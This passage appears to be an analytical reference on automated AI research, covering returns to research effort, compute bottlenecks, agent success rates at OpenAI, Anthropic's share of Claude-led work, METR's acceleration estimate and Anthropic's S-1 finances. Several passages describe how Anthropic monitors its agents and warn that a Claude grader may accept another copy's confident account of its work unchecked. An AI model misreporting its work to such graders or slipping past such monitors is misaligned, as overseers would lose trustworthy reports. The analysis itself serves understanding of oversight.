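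About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with only the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran their experiments on one machine with eight much older chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

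However, excluding those nine, the compute behind a new innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth by a factor of four to five a year in the compute for frontier training runs, so experiments seem to have grown too, but more slowly. If so, the truth lies somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute a laboratory needs. He counted the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. He also had no access to unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One commenter on the slow-company post, who doesn't work at a frontier laboratory, guesses that developers test new training methods on runs at least a hundredth the size of the final one before adopting them. If so, only a laboratory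 with a large cluster can find out whether an idea from an outsider with eight chips is worth using.

### Work that more chips cannot buy

The worked example assumes that agents can do everything researchers do and that many copies of a weak model are as good as a few copies of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects the second assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

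Tadepalli therefore divides model quality into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute. A laboratory needs progress in both. If only efficiency improves, agents finish the tasks they can do sooner but then have to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, leaving less compute for each.

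In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on a laboratory's research, and extra chips can't raise it. With his baseline value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling almost sixfold. A rival with plenty of chips could therefore still fall behind a laboratory whose agents can do tasks that the rival's agents can't. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the number of human researchers, so hiring keeps some of its value as long as any essential task needs a person, even in a laboratory where agents do nearly everything.

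Tadepalli then asks whether progress would speed up with no new chips or researchers. That requires each doubling of research effort to more than double both efficiency and the capability ceiling. For efficiency, he compares how fast the cost of a fixed task has fallen with how fast laboratories have added staff, and gets 1.07 doublings. For the capability ceiling, he uses measurements by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, and gets 3.45.

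Both numbers are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49%, a figure Tadepalli deliberately does not call a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. He also leaves out experimental compute, so the result does not cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Adding experimental compute to the model could only make acceleration harder.

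### Whether automated research would speed up

Most of this work reduces the question to one number, the returns to research effort (r). This is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose agents do all the research, and software twice as good supplies twice as much AI labour. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the agents improve, and progress slows down.

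In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ. A is software quality, E is research labour, λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in step with A, and r is λ/β. The group, which includes senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

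Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about seventeen months progress is ten times faster than at the start.

That timetable is too uncertain to rely on. Two of the three 90% ranges extend well below 1, and Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Tadepalli cites a study of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which found that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If compute stopped growing, such changes might help much less. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the estimates of r upwards.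 They also give reasons why r might be higher than estimated, such as improvements made after initial training, which most of the studies leave out.

The three estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill also tried accounting for compute, giving it an exponent of about two thirds and labour the remaining third. This cut the returns roughly threefold and put them below 1. They concluded that better analysis of existing data won't settle the matter, and proposed experiments such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

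Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress in AI would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many tests of AI models, and one point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. The researchers reach this estimate without choosing a production function.

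They put the actual gain at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI barely helped engineers, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The productivity multiple would have had to be about ten to reach the threshold over those 16 points. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, gives one reason why such reports exaggerate the effect on research: a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

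The 9% is an average over more than a year in which the benefit was rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Below the threshold, agents still speed up research, but a laboratory needs a growing supply of chips, people or data to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues add the revenue flywheel to their model as a second loop that can provide that supply. They point out that the flywheel applies to a single AI company as well as to a whole economy, and that it could produce an acceleration that research alone would not.

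### When a small lead widens

Suppose two laboratories have the same compute, do all their research with agents and learn nothing from each other. In Chan and colleagues' equation, software quality, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, the leader's software grows faster in percentage terms, so its percentage lead widens. If r is 1, that lead stays the same, and if r is below 1, it shrinks.

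The delay in months stays the same in all three cases, as it did for OpenBrain's rival. With the average values above, a three-month lead initially makes software about one and a half times as good, and about eleven times as good by the time the leader's progress is ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability.

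More compute can offset this. The next table, also this reference's own calculation, shows how much compute a follower needs to stop the lead from widening when the leader's software is twice as good. With more than that, the follower starts to catch up. The last column adds experiments as in the worked example, with a = 0.55, and treats r as the return to all research effort.

| Value of r | Follower's compute if only labour matters | Follower's compute if experiments matter too |
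|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.87 times the leader's | 0.64 times the leader's |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times the leader's | 0.82 times the leader's |
| 1.9 | 1.39 times the leader's | 1.02 times the leader's |

Even at the top of the range, if research needs no experiments, a follower with 39% more compute can stop a leader whose software is twice as good from widening its lead. Once experiments matter, a leader with equal compute widens its lead only if r is above about 1.8. These results assume that agents can do every task. If the leader's model can do essential work that the follower's can't, Tadepalli's ceiling applies and the extra chips help much less.

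Real followers also copy the leader. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a laboratory a year behind could match the leader's earlier capability with a few percent of the original training compute or less. To the extent that secrecy slows this catch-up, it would protect a lead more than a high r would.

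Training time limits what a leader can do with a short head start. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. A leader three months ahead may therefore finish only one more run before its rival reaches the same point, unless the leader's agents can shorten the runs or keep improving a model it has already trained.

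## OpenAI and Anthropic: how much of the research AI now does

Many of those estimates assume that agents can do everything a researcher does. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much their agents already do, and OpenAI published more in November. By August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work, up from almost none in February. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing, without human intervention, nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Each company measured its own agents, and neither figure shows how much faster the companies' models are improving.

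### What OpenAI counts

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June they had done less than one.

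To get this ratio, OpenAI adds up all the agents' running time, including that of agents started by other agents, and converts it into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates it as 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday. The ratio measures running time, not how much research the agents get done. An agent that takes six hours to fix a bug adds six times as much to the total as one that fixes it in an hour, so slower agents would raise the ratio.

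OpenAI also values its researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives $2,400 for October, with $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000, more than most engineers earn. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than that, but if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, it gives up roughly the list price.

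OpenAI warned that some of the fourfold rise in the bill since August may come from more expensive models and changes in how the agents work, so the amount of research may not have quadrupled. The investor Tunguz compares the agents to a factory's second and third shifts, which add hours of work but also have to be paid for.

Success rates are more informative. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It updated the method in November. Under the updated method, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

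OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could bias the trend either way. If researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the model is no better. If they have started giving agents harder tasks instead, the trend understates how much the agents have improved. The September rates also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which are common in research.

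Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The other 75% include tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, so the summary above Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) is wrong to count them all as failures. OpenAI found in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

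These rates are for single tasks, but improving a model takes a series of them. Someone has to design the improvement, write the tests, build the infrastructure, catch the bugs and fit the result into the main training run, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. If a project consists of five tasks and agents succeed at each 46% of the time, they will complete all five without help about 2% of the time, assuming the successes are independent. At 79%, they would complete all five 31% of the time. A modest rise in the success rate could therefore greatly extend how long agents can work alone, but at present a person has to be available for nearly every project.

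People also still do most of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Agents did more of every activity in August than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Choosing a research direction takes far fewer words than writing the code for it, so planning would look small by this measure even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI's description of how it works is better evidence, and it says that people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale them up.

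OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any other time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI says it had many more chips by then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

### How Anthropic grades its own work

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At AL0, people work without AI. At the next levels, AI first assists them and then collaborates with them. At AL4, AI leads, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. At AL5, AI can do the task without a person.

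The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done this work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly, which should make the trend easier to judge than a single figure would.

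The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much Claude's abilities improved. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved many of them past it at once. For the same reason, the share could rise slowly for a while even if Claude kept improving at the same pace.

Using Claude to grade Claude is a more serious weakness. Two copies of a model may share blind spots, and the grader could accept another copy's confident account of its work without checking it. The sample also includes only work that left a written record, so if researchers settle the important questions in conversation, it will miss some of the work that people do and overstate the share that Claude leads.

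Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily mean that Claude produces a quarter of the progress. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now take none, and nothing else has changed. Research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower if supervising Claude takes time.

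Anthropic has automated much of its safety monitoring. Software checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but without the automated monitoring Anthropic would need many more people to run agents on this scale.

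### From more code to more research

Anthropic has also reported that its staff were producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. In July METR (2026) published a note estimating how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, then eight times as much code makes each researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive.

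The note concludes that other ways of combining code and other work also give a gain of more than twofold. If the two were useful only in fixed proportions, a researcher's output could at most double even if code took no time to write, and writing more than twice as much code would be pointless. Staff were writing eight times as much, so either the extra code was useful or they had stopped caring whether it was.

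The second possibility is hard to rule out. Kwa, the METR researcher who did the calculation, assumes that each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the online discussion, one reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Now that code takes less work to write, it is worth trying ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, and most of those ideas are probably worse.

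OpenAI asked its researchers more directly. In a hypothetical survey reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If so, six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.67 times as productive. Together, the two answers imply a labour exponent of about 0.41 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, between the one third suggested by laboratories' spending and the 0.55 used earlier. With that exponent, total research output would be about 1.23 times what it would be without agents.

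Surveys like this are weak evidence, though. METR (2026) objected in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff had too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough, and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar complaint about Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain, asking exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. OpenAI's researchers were also considering a hypothetical trade. Someone asked to give up 40% of a team may well imagine losing the weakest 40%, and almost certainly doesn't include themselves in that group.

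### METR's estimate and the compute objection

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

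For the first part of its calculation, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the details of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR then guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the central estimate, Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by roughly 60%. That fits reasonably well with the figures on code. If each researcher is 2.83 times as productive and labour's exponent is between a third and 0.55, total research goes up by a factor of between 1.4 and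 1.8.

The measurement is much firmer than the 80%, a judgement that no outsider can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

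Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders are therefore likely to be late in noticing that a laboratory is pulling ahead of its rivals.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. A real difference between Anthropic and the rest would be a sign of entrenchment. But METR says the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

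Compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR (2026) noted in July that measuring AI's contribution to progress also requires estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. But compute was already growing fast before the acceleration, so it can explain the acceleration only if its growth has sped up.

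A simple calculation gives an idea of how much faster. Suppose the index rises in line with the logarithm of compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and both used to triple every year, so that the product grew ninefold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, the product would have to grow 65-fold a year. The share of the acceleration due to compute would then be:

| New yearly growth in compute | Share of the acceleration it explains |
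|---|---|
| 3 times, as before | 0% |
| 4 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 35% |
| 10 times | 61% |

METR's guess leaves 20% of the change to causes other than AI, which corresponds to compute growing by a factor of about four and a half a year. The starting figures are only illustrative, but with similar ones, compute growth would have to speed up a great deal to explain most of the change.

Popst's version of the objection avoids this problem. In a comment on another analysis of AI progress, Popst suggests that laboratories are scaling up methods that are much more expensive to scale but started from a very low base. A training method that uses 1% of a laboratory's compute can grow a hundredfold without the laboratory buying more chips. Once it uses most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The acceleration would therefore be real but temporary, and AI researchers would have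 contributed little to it.

As evidence, Popst says that the index sped up at least eighteen months before coding tools helped researchers, and cites Epoch AI's finding that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in 2024. So the index can accelerate without AI doing the research. But METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of that acceleration, and METR found a further one. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Popst's explanation could well account for their contribution, but it less easily explains an acceleration that continues a year later, unless another method that needs few resources has since taken over.

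The two explanations also overlap, because agents run on chips. If a laboratory gives its agents ten times as much compute, some of the progress that METR credits to AI is also the result of more compute.

METR's findings support the claim that AI now does a substantial part of the research, but they don't establish that it does most of it. The findings surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

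### Whether hired researchers matter less

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* looked ahead to AI systems that develop their own successors. It considers three futures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the middle one, AI does much of the development while people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of an organisation of 100,000. Such a laboratory would have little need for mass hiring, but it would care a great deal about which people it employed.

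OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. If researchers spend a tenth of their week deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, and agents take over everything else, the laboratory could do the same research with a tenth of the people. Or it could keep everyone and do ten times as much, provided it had enough chips. In both cases each person's decisions would affect ten times as much research, so the quality of their judgement would matter more.

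Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. At that level of spending, someone whose choices made the research 1% more productive would be worth $50 million a year. By this reasoning, pay packages in the tens of millions look much less strange, and they would make even more sense as compute budgets grow.

An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that its researchers had more experiments to run than chips available. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the hardware, making up about 85% of the drop. If good experiments are waiting for chips, deciding which to run first is valuable work.

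Agents have replaced some of the more routine help that OpenAI's researchers gave one another. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people posted instead. This fits the bottleneck argument's prediction that some skills will lose value before others, though the evidence comes from only one company and is mostly anecdotal.

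Pay for the best researchers would be a better test. If the argument is right, their pay should keep rising while laboratories hire fewer people for each unit of compute. If agents can replace the best researchers as well, their pay should eventually fall. We can't tell which is happening from the enormous packages that Hyperdimensional cited, because laboratories were already offering them by early 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work.

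Another reason to hire a rival's researchers is to learn what they know, and automation doesn't remove that reason. Anthropic kept METR from publishing details that might help other developers, and some Anthropic employees presumably know those details. A laboratory with a million capable agents might still pay a great deal for someone who could tell it which experiments had worked elsewhere. The most valuable hires could then be people who have seen a leader's methods, even if agents could do the rest of their job.

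Hiring has not stopped. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI staff's contributions to safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September. The company attributed the rise partly to new hires and partly to people moving from other work. Across the United States, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, counted 331,445 job postings for AI developers in 2025, about a fifth of all such postings since 2010. It estimated that 519,000 people were doing such work in March 2026. These figures cover everyone who builds AI systems, and demand for them could boom as ordinary companies adopt AI, even if frontier laboratories needed fewer researchers.

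In Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the roles open in March at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling a product and getting customers to use it. They also point to "forward deployed engineers", who make AI work inside a customer's business, as a sign of how difficult it can be to get customers to use the product.

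Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because one advertisement can cover several jobs and companies often approach star researchers privately. The March postings also predate most of the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, so the study can't show whether the laboratories have since cut back on researchers. It found that they were looking for many more people to bring in customers as they began to hand research over to agents.

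## Anthropic's accounts: research compute and the customers who pay for it

The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show how much of its research those customers pay for. A US company files an S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the main results from the amendment. Revenue from July to September was almost $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. The compute costs in the table come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The first-quarter figures are those for the first half minus those for the second quarter. Amounts are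 in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 71% | 48% | 58% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation-matching programme. That charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

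The rise in compute from 48% to 58% of revenue means each dollar spent on compute brought in less revenue. Much of the rise may be due to higher prices, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $7.4 billion, or 44% of revenue. Anthropic plans to replace the expensive compute as new data centres open, and Dina reports TechCrunch's view that the weaker margin is probably temporary.

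The headline loss is far larger but matters much less here. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) explains that the $80 billion lost in the first half came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with Anthropic's shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no money out.

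Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so its customers covered the running costs of the whole company, including research. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. At the start of the year, by contrast, OpenAI's sales would have paid for less than half of the compute it had committed to buy.

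### Most of the compute goes to research

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of this went on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the total, which would leave up to $6.5 billion for research.

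Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, which can't be right if the whole compute bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries. If so, about $3.2 billion of it, or a third, wasn't spent on compute. That matches the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

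The split is also very close to AI 2027's forecast of 28% for customers in 2026. The forecast is a share of chips, though, and Anthropic's accounts are in dollars, so customers get more than 27% of Anthropic's capacity if it serves them on older or cheaper chips.

AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, twice as much as safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August.

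Those two percentages are surprisingly consistent. If spending follows the Cobb-Douglas exponents, with a third for labour, and Claude does 26% of the labour, agents should get about 11.5% of research compute. With the higher labour exponent of 0.55, they should get 24%. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the 26% is a share of tasks, which may differ from the share of labour. It is also unclear whether the 12% covers only running the agents or includes the experiments they start.

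Most of Anthropic's research compute still goes to training, experiments and other work that people lead. A laboratory that moved chips from serving customers to research today would mostly use them for more experiments and larger training runs.

### A chip for customers or a chip for research

Anthropic has to choose whether to use each chip it rents to serve customers or to do research. Serving customers brings in revenue straight away. Research brings in none this quarter, but it may help produce a better model, which could win customers later or do more research itself.

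Serving customers can fund far more research compute than it uses. In the first half, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, an average of $6.80 for each dollar spent. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to research would therefore give up about $6.80, which might have rented nearly seven times as many chips, or more than three times as many if short-term chips cost twice as much.

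However, the average probably overstates the financial benefit of using another chip to serve customers. The last chip Anthropic adds for customers probably serves less valuable requests than the first, and some of the revenue has to pay for salespeople and other costs. When every supplier is sold out, reassigning chips that serve customers may also be the only quick way to get more research done.

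A laboratory also has to keep enough chips for research, because it would eventually lose customers if its models fell behind those of competitors. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to people disliking some recent versions of Claude and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue rose by 47% that quarter, after more than doubling in the quarter before.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", explaining that data centres are a cost and that it is better to make money than to lose it (Fortune, 2026). Over the following six months, however, Anthropic used more than twice as much compute for research as for serving customers. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI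 to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Anthropic's usage limits also suggest that it put research ahead of serving more customers. In 2026 it capped how much subscribers could use Claude in a given period, so it turned down subscribers who wanted more. It could have served them by moving chips from research. Moving a tenth of first-half research compute would have increased the compute for customers by about 27%. Anthropic kept the limits and left most of its chips in research.

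But limiting subscribers' use saves compute with little loss of revenue. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price however much they use Claude, so the company would have reason to cap heavy use even if it did no research. Business customers mostly pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that they supplied about 80% of first-half revenue. If Anthropic had turned many of them away to protect research, that would be much better evidence that it had come to need customers less.

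In the third quarter, Anthropic's customers and researchers wanted more compute than its long-term contracts could supply, so it rented $5.0 billion of compute at a higher price. It could have spent less by cutting research or serving fewer customers, which suggests that it considered both uses worth the higher price.

A research chip may also be worth more than METR's assessment implied. METR credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this estimate leaves out how AI raises demand for compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

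If Tadepalli is right, the revenue flywheel caused much of what METR attributed to AI, because customers' money paid for the extra chips. But his argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and a company short of chips may not be able to act on its incentives.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use compute, and then move much of it from improving their models' capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In their illustrative laboratory, the share of compute spent on capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent on customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The proposal treats serving customers as a way to slow progress. Serving them does leave fewer chips for capabilities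 work, but the money they pay would make it easier to buy more chips unless something else limited the total.

### Reconciling $567 billion with $895 billion

Anthropic has promised to buy much more compute than it uses now. Press reports give very different totals for these commitments, mostly because they count different contracts.

Forlini starts with $417 billion of compute deals that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to twenty years. Capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 adds $125 billion to $150 billion, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including deals to lease chips. Mowshowitz and Downing both round the total to about $800 billion.

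The October filing left the overall total blank, so all of these figures come from adding up parts of it. The best figure to use is the one Anthropic supplied in the amendment, $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases from cloud companies | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | Compute deals starting in 2026–27, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 | Forlini |
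| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Rijo |

Some of the increase between the filings is new business. For example, the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. That explains only a small part of the gap between $750 billion and $895 billion, and the totals don't show how much of the rest came from new contracts rather than from leases that the earlier counts missed.

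The total covers up to two decades, so comparing it with one year's revenue is misleading. If Anthropic paid it evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year, compared with a compute bill of about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $154 billion a year, more than twice the current rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

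At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver, roughly one eightieth of what the company has now promised to spend. According to Kahn, many customers can reduce their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whatever happens. Anthropic tells investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

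So far customers have stayed and bought more. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That growth can't last long, but it helps explain why Anthropic was willing to sign twenty-year contracts while relying on revenue from customers who can leave next month.

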